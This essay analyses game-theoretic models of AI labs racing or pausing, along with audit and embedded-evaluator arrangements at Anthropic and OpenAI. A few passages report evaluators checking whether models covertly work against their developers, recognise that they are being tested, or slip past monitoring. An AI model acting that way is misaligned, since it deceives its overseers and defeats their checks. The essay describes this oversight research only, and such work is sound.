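| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | High |

Faster detection can keep firms from stopping. At a news rate of 0.3, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so willing firms can agree to stop. Above a rate of about 0.43, waiting for proof is better and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79, so between those two rates every equilibrium is an endless race.

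The improvement at the end is modest. The paper's upper limit on the probability that two willing firms race for ever is 90 per cent at a news rate of 2, and would still be 30 per cent with instant news. The true probabilities may be much lower.

If the odds that a firm is willing to stop are 0.09, the firms' incentives hardly affect the chance of disaster, because the probability that both are willing is less than 1 per cent. Otherwise at least one firm never stops, and a disaster is eventually certain. With these numbers, faster news can move the firms from medium to low trust only if each thinks the probability that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent.

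The problem can also arise at much higher levels of trust. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 a year, r is 0.1, α is 0.15 and β is 0.1, and each firm thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that its rival is willing. The firms can stop together as long as the mean lag is more than 6.9 years, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the lag is less than 3.4 years. Between those two lags, every equilibrium is an endless race. If the probability were 60 per cent, stopping first would become worthwhile once the lag fell to five years, and stopping together would remain possible until it fell to 2.9 years, so the firms would never pass through the low region.

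Seeing a rival more clearly can therefore do harm when firms are only just confident enough to stop together. In this model, greater confidence that the rival is willing to stop has no such drawback and makes both ways of stopping easier.

### Slowing down without stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is permanent by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be very expensive for a firm. But the training pauses of 2026 were temporary, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits them better. In this model, each firm sees its rival's progress and chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g < 1.

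The hazard is zero while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it is positive and may grow with distance. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. Racing means moving at speed 1, while pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, without danger.

Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, and that α and β are defined as before, with α greater than β. The profits of two equally advanced firms grow at α − β if they race and at g(α − β) if they pace together. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) and spares it the hazard h. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down in return.

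These two costs separate three regions:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not. A firm in the lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, because it can avoid the hazard until the rival catches up.

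These results apply to firms whose conduct depends only on their current positions, not on either firm's past conduct. If the hazard grows with distance, an effective hazard calculated from the value of racing replaces h.

For example, let α be 0.3 a year, β 0.25, r 0.1 and g 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.025 and 0.15. The table shows the results for different hazards. Its third column gives the longest pause that two equally advanced firms above the threshold would take to let safety catch up. The last column covers hidden development, discussed below.

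| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Equilibria | Longest worthwhile pause | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Racing only | – | – |
| 0.03 | Both | 1.2 years | 6 months |
| 0.05 | Both | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.10 | Both | 8.0 years | 8.9 years |
| 0.16 | Pacing only | 9.0 years | No limit |

The firms will pause only for a limited time, because they forgo growth while they wait and the danger continues. If they are so far above the threshold that safety would need longer than that to catch up, they keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started on the threshold. Firms that delay restraint may therefore find that it is no longer worthwhile.

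In the middle region, both firms are better off pacing, except at its lower edge, where they are indifferent. But neither can bring this about by slowing down if its rival is set on racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which a firm on the threshold has a small lead. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival were ready to pace once it caught up.

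Faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier. In the yearly example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.01 and 0.06, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.02 and always racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.10. But in another case in the paper, the hazard grows in proportion to distance above the threshold. If it grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

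Firms that remember past conduct can threaten to race forever if either stops pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. With a constant hazard, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so the threat does not make permanent pacing possible for less dangerous technologies.

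In the middle region with a constant hazard, if r + h is below α, memory also allows an equilibrium that gives both firms higher profits than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own comes later. For all the hazards in the middle region of the table, r + h is below α. The equilibrium both firms prefer may therefore be more dangerous than pacing.

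### How long development can stay hidden

A company can develop a model internally long before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this delay in one version of its analysis, which has a fixed deployment lag L. Until a model has existed for that long, the rival cannot see it, and it produces no profit or danger.

A lag here delays the punishment for racing, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it delays the reward for stopping. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and one secretly races. Its rival notices nothing for L years and then races too, but by then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival cannot close. In the yearly example, a lag of two years gives a lead equal to one year of development at full speed. This lead keeps the cheat's profit 28 per cent higher than it would be if the two firms were level, until a disaster occurs.

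For a constant hazard, write a for r − α + gβ + h and b for r − α + β + h. Secret racing is then worth

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

per unit of profit at the moment when the faster models first come into use. The first term is profit earned before the rival finds out, and the second is profit afterwards. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest lag that pacing can survive is the one at which the two values are equal, and the last column of the table comes from this calculation.

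The longest detection lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. Below 0.025 a year, pacing fails however short the lag. At 0.03, it fails if development can stay hidden for more than about six months. At 0.05, the limit is 2.6 years, because the higher hazard makes a firm that cheats more likely to lose everything. Above 0.15, the danger alone deters secret racing, so the lag no longer matters.

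Pacing is possible at these lags but not guaranteed. When development is hidden, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race at every lag, even at a hazard of 0.16. If an equally advanced rival is racing, a firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's models would still expose both firms to it.

The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. If a company normally hid its models for nine months and the hazard was 0.03, pacing would fail. An evaluator that told rivals about the company's progress within three months would make pacing possible. This gives Amodei's first proposal a purpose besides showing that a company is careful. But an evaluator shortens the lag only if its findings reach competitors, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence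 from METR's report.

### False news, more firms and disputed danger

In both models, news about a rival can arrive late but is always accurate. If firms also faced false alarms, they could wait for confirmation before punishing a rival, but the longer delay would make cheating more profitable.

Both models also have only two firms. The argument for a ceiling under perfect observation extends to more firms, but Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on late news, trust or pacing. More firms would probably make stopping harder. If each of five firms has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is 59 per cent. The firm that stops first also has to wait until the last of its rivals has heard that it stopped.

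These models assume that rival firms know the hazard and agree on it. AI companies do not know it, and their estimates may differ widely. In the yearly example, a company that put the hazard at 0.05 would be willing to pace, while one that put it at 0.02 would race even if it could see everything its rival did. Evidence about the hazard might settle that disagreement, but better monitoring would not.

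In the models, the firms choose only their speed. The safety threshold rises at a rate that neither firm can influence, so the models cannot show whether rivals would fund the research that raises it or free-ride on each other's work.

The analysis also assumes that only released AI models can cause a disaster. If unreleased ones could too, secret racing would be less attractive, because the danger would begin before the extra revenue. But the analysis fixes the firms' top speed, which could make secret racing look less attractive than it is. If hidden models speed up work on their successors, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they can, a secret lead would grow faster the longer it lasted, and pacing would hold only if detection lags were shorter than those in the table.

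## Which market conditions turn restraint into racing

An industry drifts towards racing when most of its firms lose their restraint and do not regain it. This definition excludes a lapse by a single firm and a punishment that ends on schedule.

Firms can drift from restraint into racing for three reasons. The market may change so that restraint is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm gains by racing even if it fully trusts its rivals. Restraint may still be an equilibrium, but firms lose confidence in each other and settle on mutual racing, which is also an equilibrium. Errors can also build up while the market stays the same, for instance if firms keep underestimating each other's safety effort.

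Faster releases look the same to an outsider whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Reassurance won't stop a firm that would race even against a rival it trusts, but it is most of what a firm needs if it has only lost confidence in its rival. If firms are racing because they misjudged each other's safety effort, they have to correct their estimates or forgive more bad signals.

A temporary market condition can also start racing that continues after the condition ends. Suppose a large government contract makes racing worthwhile for a year. When the contract ends, restraint is possible again, but each firm has watched the others race and may expect them to continue.

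### Bigger rewards for the faster firm

In the two-firm game, a firm that races alone earns 3 and its restrained rival earns 0. Suppose the market changes so that the racer earns 4 and the rival loses 1. Each firm still earns 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing.

| What restraint requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a public signal above | 2 | 3 |
| Discount factor, if firms see each other perfectly | 0.50 | 0.67 |
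| Discount factor, if a signal is bad 10% of the time under restraint and 50% if one firm races | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Confidence that the rival will start with restraint, at a discount factor of 0.9 | 11% | 22% |
| The same, at a discount factor of 0.7 | 43% | 86% |

The first three rows show when restraint stops being an equilibrium. If firms punish only when a fast release coincides with an independent cut in safety hiring, their signal has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Firms could sustain restraint with this signal before the change, but afterwards they cannot, however patient they are.

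The last two rows assume perfect observation and show how confident a firm must be that its rival will show restraint. At a discount factor of 0.7, restraint is an equilibrium both before and after, but a firm now has to be 86 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before it will risk its own. This threshold, unlike the first three rows, also depends on how much a restrained firm loses when its rival races. If the restrained firm's payoff fell from 0 to −1 and the racer still earned 3, the required confidence would rise from 43 to 60 per cent. Firms could therefore start racing because they fear being left behind, even if winning had become no more attractive.

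Gan quantifies this effect in AI with a model of three labs, each choosing what share of its computing power to put into capability research during a period of very rapid progress. When a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5, the labs put in 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a head start matters half as much, they put in 8 per cent and the chance drops to 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 per cent.

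Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release AI too early when the first to market gains a lot, especially if their technologies are similar. When the advantage of being first is small, firms may instead wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. This waiting might look like restraint to a competitor, but it would end as soon as the experiments succeeded.

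### Knowing how capable a rival is

A new model's benchmark scores show rivals how capable a firm is, but reveal little about its safety effort. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system is safe with probability s, and otherwise a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

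Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff would be almost s − Δ if it won this way and s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so it accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has to cut safety heavily to stay ahead, while one with a lead of at least e can be completely safe.

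The table gives the chance of a disaster for two teams with e = 1, so that each gains nothing if the other wins.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 23% |

When μ is 4, capability varies so much that a team that doesn't know where the two teams stand gains little by reducing its safety effort, because luck will probably decide the race anyway. When both teams do know, some find they are almost level, and those races are dangerous.

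In this model, even the smallest lead in speed guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for races in which a lead only improves a team's odds. Rivals in such races compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, also finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most assumptions.

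The effect of published benchmark scores depends partly on whether customers can easily switch to a better product later. If they can, a narrow lead does not secure the market, and the scores may calm a race by revealing wide gaps between firms. If the first firm to reach some level of capability keeps the market, the same scores could make close rivals more reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives examples of technologies that endangered people well before anyone had won. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's,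 whatever the rivals know about each other.

### More firms in the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

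They also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

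Suppose three equal firms race to build AGI, for a prize worth 12. There is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, in which each firm loses 10 and nobody gets the prize. Each firm expects 0.6 × 12/3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so all three would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 35 per cent, that firm expects −3.5, so it stays in the race.

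A firm in this position has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, even while it spends heavily on development. Public warnings from AI executives can therefore be sincere even when their firms are racing.

Whether extra resources improve safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because a firm that values AGI has a reason to spend some of the extra resources on protecting it. Above the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a market with many firms but increase it in a market with few.

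In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race even though each new lab brings its own computing power and takes none from the others. With more labs, each one counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from which to take the prize, so it requires a larger safety gain before it will accept another month of delay. That month must reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period) by 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Research rises from 11 per cent of computing power with two labs to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then 81 per cent.

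These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, the pressure from competition for the prize peaks at three labs and then eases. Individual labs may then slow down as more enter, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, up to five labs.

In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), Polborn, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's model, the danger already arises with two competitors, and adding more makes the race less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. A merger between two careful firms would achieve little in such a market if the most reckless firm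 remained.

Theory therefore does not support a general rule that fewer firms means more restraint. The strongest support for such a link comes from models in which, as more firms enter, each firm's share of a common pool shrinks or each firm bears less of the danger it creates. Both conditions seem plausible for AI labs that compete for the same chips and staff.

### What one lab achieves by slowing down

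Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can be better off. Gan's calibration indicates roughly how much such a commitment might achieve.

The baseline, with its three labs and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, follows a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut research to 0.06 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If only one lab cut its research to that level, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule.

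Gan gives this figure only for the baseline, but applying the model's formulas to the paper's other results gives rough estimates for different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Share of the common rule's risk reduction |
|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 27% |
| Prize half as large | 22% |
| Prize about three times as large | 31% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 31% |
| Two labs | 80% |
| Four labs | 12% |

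The two rows for a different prize use an adjusted value for a head start, so that the labs still put 50 per cent of their computing power into research when they all race.

The number of labs matters far more than the other assumptions. When one of two labs slows down, the other has no rival left to race and cuts its own research from 11 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. When one of three slows down, the other two still compete with each other, and with four labs, the remaining three keep racing at the maximum. A lab that hopes to lead by example should therefore give more weight to how many serious rivals it has than to how dangerous the technology is.

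When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals can even respond by speeding up. Each rival is now more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But a further head start may also raise its chances by more than before, which favours speed. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without winning. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals would not respond to a very small slowdown. With four labs, the prize would have to be more than eight times what each lab would keep without winning.

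In all these estimates, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so no lab can slow down on condition that the others follow, or speed up again if they don't. A lab that could do either might achieve more.

### Firms that fall behind

A firm that falls behind can give up, take more risks to catch up, or make a deal with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to develop one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the size of the gap between leader and laggard determines whether they can avoid a race.

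In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs to play companies in such a race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

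Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had sometimes chosen Safe, and a player who lost the race faced no risk.

A single round was a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 point if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. Whether the whole race was a prisoner's dilemma depended on the maximum risk. The table shows a player's expected total if both stick to one choice throughout, along with how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

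| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance | 56% |

With these fixed choices, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the groups faced a maximum risk in that range. But players could also switch between choices. Against a rival that always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once, gain a half-step lead and then choose Safe for the rest of the race. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, this would earn about 103 points in a nine-round race, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Because such a small lead earns so much more, unconditional restraint is very hard to sustain.

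Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks also did not predict how they would play. People chose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent, but the researchers ran that group later, and about 70 per cent of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

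The clearest pattern came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it than otherwise. A different statistical model, which the researchers had specified in advance to test risk preferences, gives a ratio of only 1.3, and that estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. People probably tend to match a rival's racing, but the experiment doesn't establish how strongly.

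The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. Position has no clear effect in an analysis that ignores these differences.

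The effect of position is also hard to study because Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like to race tend to end up in front. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. The design may also exaggerate that effect, because a losing player faced no risk and had little to lose by gambling on catching up. AI companies that trail their rivals can still cause accidents that harm others. In the experiment, a player's setback could not harm anyone else, so the results provide little evidence about how people race when they share the danger.

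*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how 340 people and seven language models played the same game, with 60 sets of choices from each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54 per cent, but its choices depended much less on its opponent's last move than people's did.

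Language models may not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. In another test, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with arbitrary letters changed what the model chose. Simulated races between such models are therefore poor evidence of how firms would behave.

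Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither model raced steadily more as the group grew. The payoffs changed with the number of players too, which makes this result hard to interpret.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). But when its instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players who had already chosen Unsafe more often were more likely to be in the lead.

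## Audits and other ways to make safety effort verifiable

Firms that race because they have misjudged each other need better information, and a rival's own account of itself is a poor source. Disclosure is a company telling others about its conduct, as in a system card or the figures on its models' perplexity over time that OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) called that release an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company's claim is verifiable when someone who doesn't depend on the company's word can check it against evidence the company has not selected. An audit counts as verification only if the auditor can choose what to look at and is free to report a bad result.

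### What an audit is worth

Under the joint punishment described earlier, each firm earns at most 2 − p/(q − p) per period, where p is the probability of a bad signal if both firms restrain and q is the probability if one races. An audit can raise q, lower p, or both. The table also gives the smallest punishment that deters racing, 1/(q − p).

| Signal | p | q | Punishment needed | Best average profit | Lowest δ |
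|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.750 | 0.77 |
| Better detection | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 0.59 |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 1.958 | 0.68 |

Neither firm races in equilibrium, so every punishment follows a false alarm. Better detection helps only by letting the firms use a milder punishment, which they still carry out in one period out of ten. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.02 leaves the punishment nearly as harsh, but the firms carry it out a fifth as often. The loss from punishment depends only on the likelihood ratio q/p, where q is the detection rate and p is the false alarm rate. Raising q to 0.9 lifts that ratio from 5 to 9, while lowering p to 0.02 lifts it to 25. Perfect detection alone (q = 1) would bring the average payoff to 1.889, whereas an audit that removed every false alarm would bring it to 2.

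Less patient firms may still need detection more. With a discount factor of 0.65, the firms could sustain restraint with the second signal but not the third, because they could not credibly threaten a punishment as large as 2.08.

Firms need not pay for an audit in every period. Fast releases could not sustain restraint by themselves because they were too common among restrained firms (p = 0.4 and q = 0.6). Suppose the firms call in an auditor only after a fast release, and race only if the auditor finds that one of them was racing. If the auditor is wrong one time in ten, regardless of why the release was fast, p falls to 0.04 and q to 0.54, and the best average is 1.92. Auditing in every period would give 1.875, so firms with a discount factor of at least 0.68 do better by auditing only after fast releases. This works because the release and the audit give false signals for different reasons.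 An auditor who relied on the same press reports as everyone else would add very little.

### When more observation helps

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that firms can sustain at least as much cooperation when a public signal becomes more accurate. Intuitively, they could always discard the extra accuracy, for instance by tossing a coin in public to decide whether to ignore a bad signal. The result concerns information about what firms have already done. It assumes that all the firms receive this information and that it reveals nothing else, but real inspections often reveal other things too.

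### Trade secrets and the timing of a breach

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also show an enemy how to attack. States can then reach a deal only if some level of inspection can verify compliance without leaving the inspected state too exposed.

An AI company that opens its records to an audit risks losing its lead. Suppose an audit raises each firm's average profit from 1.75 to 1.875 but also passes know-how worth 0.2 per period from the leader to the laggard. The leader would end up with 1.675, less than it earns without the audit, so it refuses, although the two firms together would gain 0.25. The laggard could pay the leader to accept. A payment would not help, however, if the leaked know-how sped up both firms and made the technology more dangerous.

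An auditor can get around the problem by publishing its verdict and keeping the evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did roughly this. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. A rival then has to trust METR's judgement, which is harder because, as METR acknowledged, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

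Transparency can also show a firm when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, study cartels whose members each keep to a home market. A member that can see conditions in the other markets can choose the best time to invade one. If it sees only its own market, it has to guess, and cheating earns less on average. Privacy also makes punishment harder, so it helps a cartel only if it hurts the cheat more than it hurts the members who have to respond.

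In the two-firm game, suppose racing alone brings a gain of 0.5 in half of all periods and 1.5 in the other half, and each firm sees its rival's past conduct perfectly. If the firms can't tell which kind of period they are in, they weigh the average gain of 1, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough for restraint. If they can tell, they need a discount factor of 0.6 to restrain when the gain is 1.5. Firms with a discount factor of 0.55 could therefore restrain in every period and earn 2 if they can't tell the periods apart, but might restrain only in the low-gain periods and earn 1.5 if they can.

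An audit report that revealed a rival's failed training run could undermine restraint, because a firm would learn that a short sprint might win the market. A report on whether both firms kept their commitments over the past six months would not have this effect. What a report reveals about a firm's current position can therefore matter as much as how accurately it describes past conduct.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

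Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

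Amodei proposed evaluators who work inside the company and can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

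The limits on access reflect the worry about trade secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details when an assessment needs them. The METR team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work. METR now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could compare the two without revealing either firm's secrets to the other, but the Anthropic team's separation makes this difficult.

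Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A rival can learn something from a review that SecureBio publishes, but if none appears, the rival can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing or Anthropic objected.

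Anthropic's policy requires an independent third party to review a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar, and Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with assessments by four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR runs two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers,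 but will publish its findings.

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule may well discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

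Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does record that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out what the assessors were not allowed to see and discount a clean report accordingly.

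### The White House accord and two California bills

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord of 29 September. Each promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee these measures. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to that committee, with no promise to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, but will meet regularly to set standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duty.

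| | What outsiders examine | Who learns the result | How soon | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents, company practices | The public, minus redactions | A week after the work ended, for METR's November assessment | Bad publicity |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Alignment, safeguards, monitoring | OpenAI and the public | Apollo Research's work lasts four months | Bad publicity |
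| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board | No deadline | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |

Both evaluator programmes had begun by December. Neither sets a fixed penalty for the company, so any punishment would have to come from rivals, customers or governments that read the reports. A rival learns nothing directly from an audit reported only to the company's board. The accord might make each company somewhat safer, but on its own it gives competitors little reason to trust each other more.

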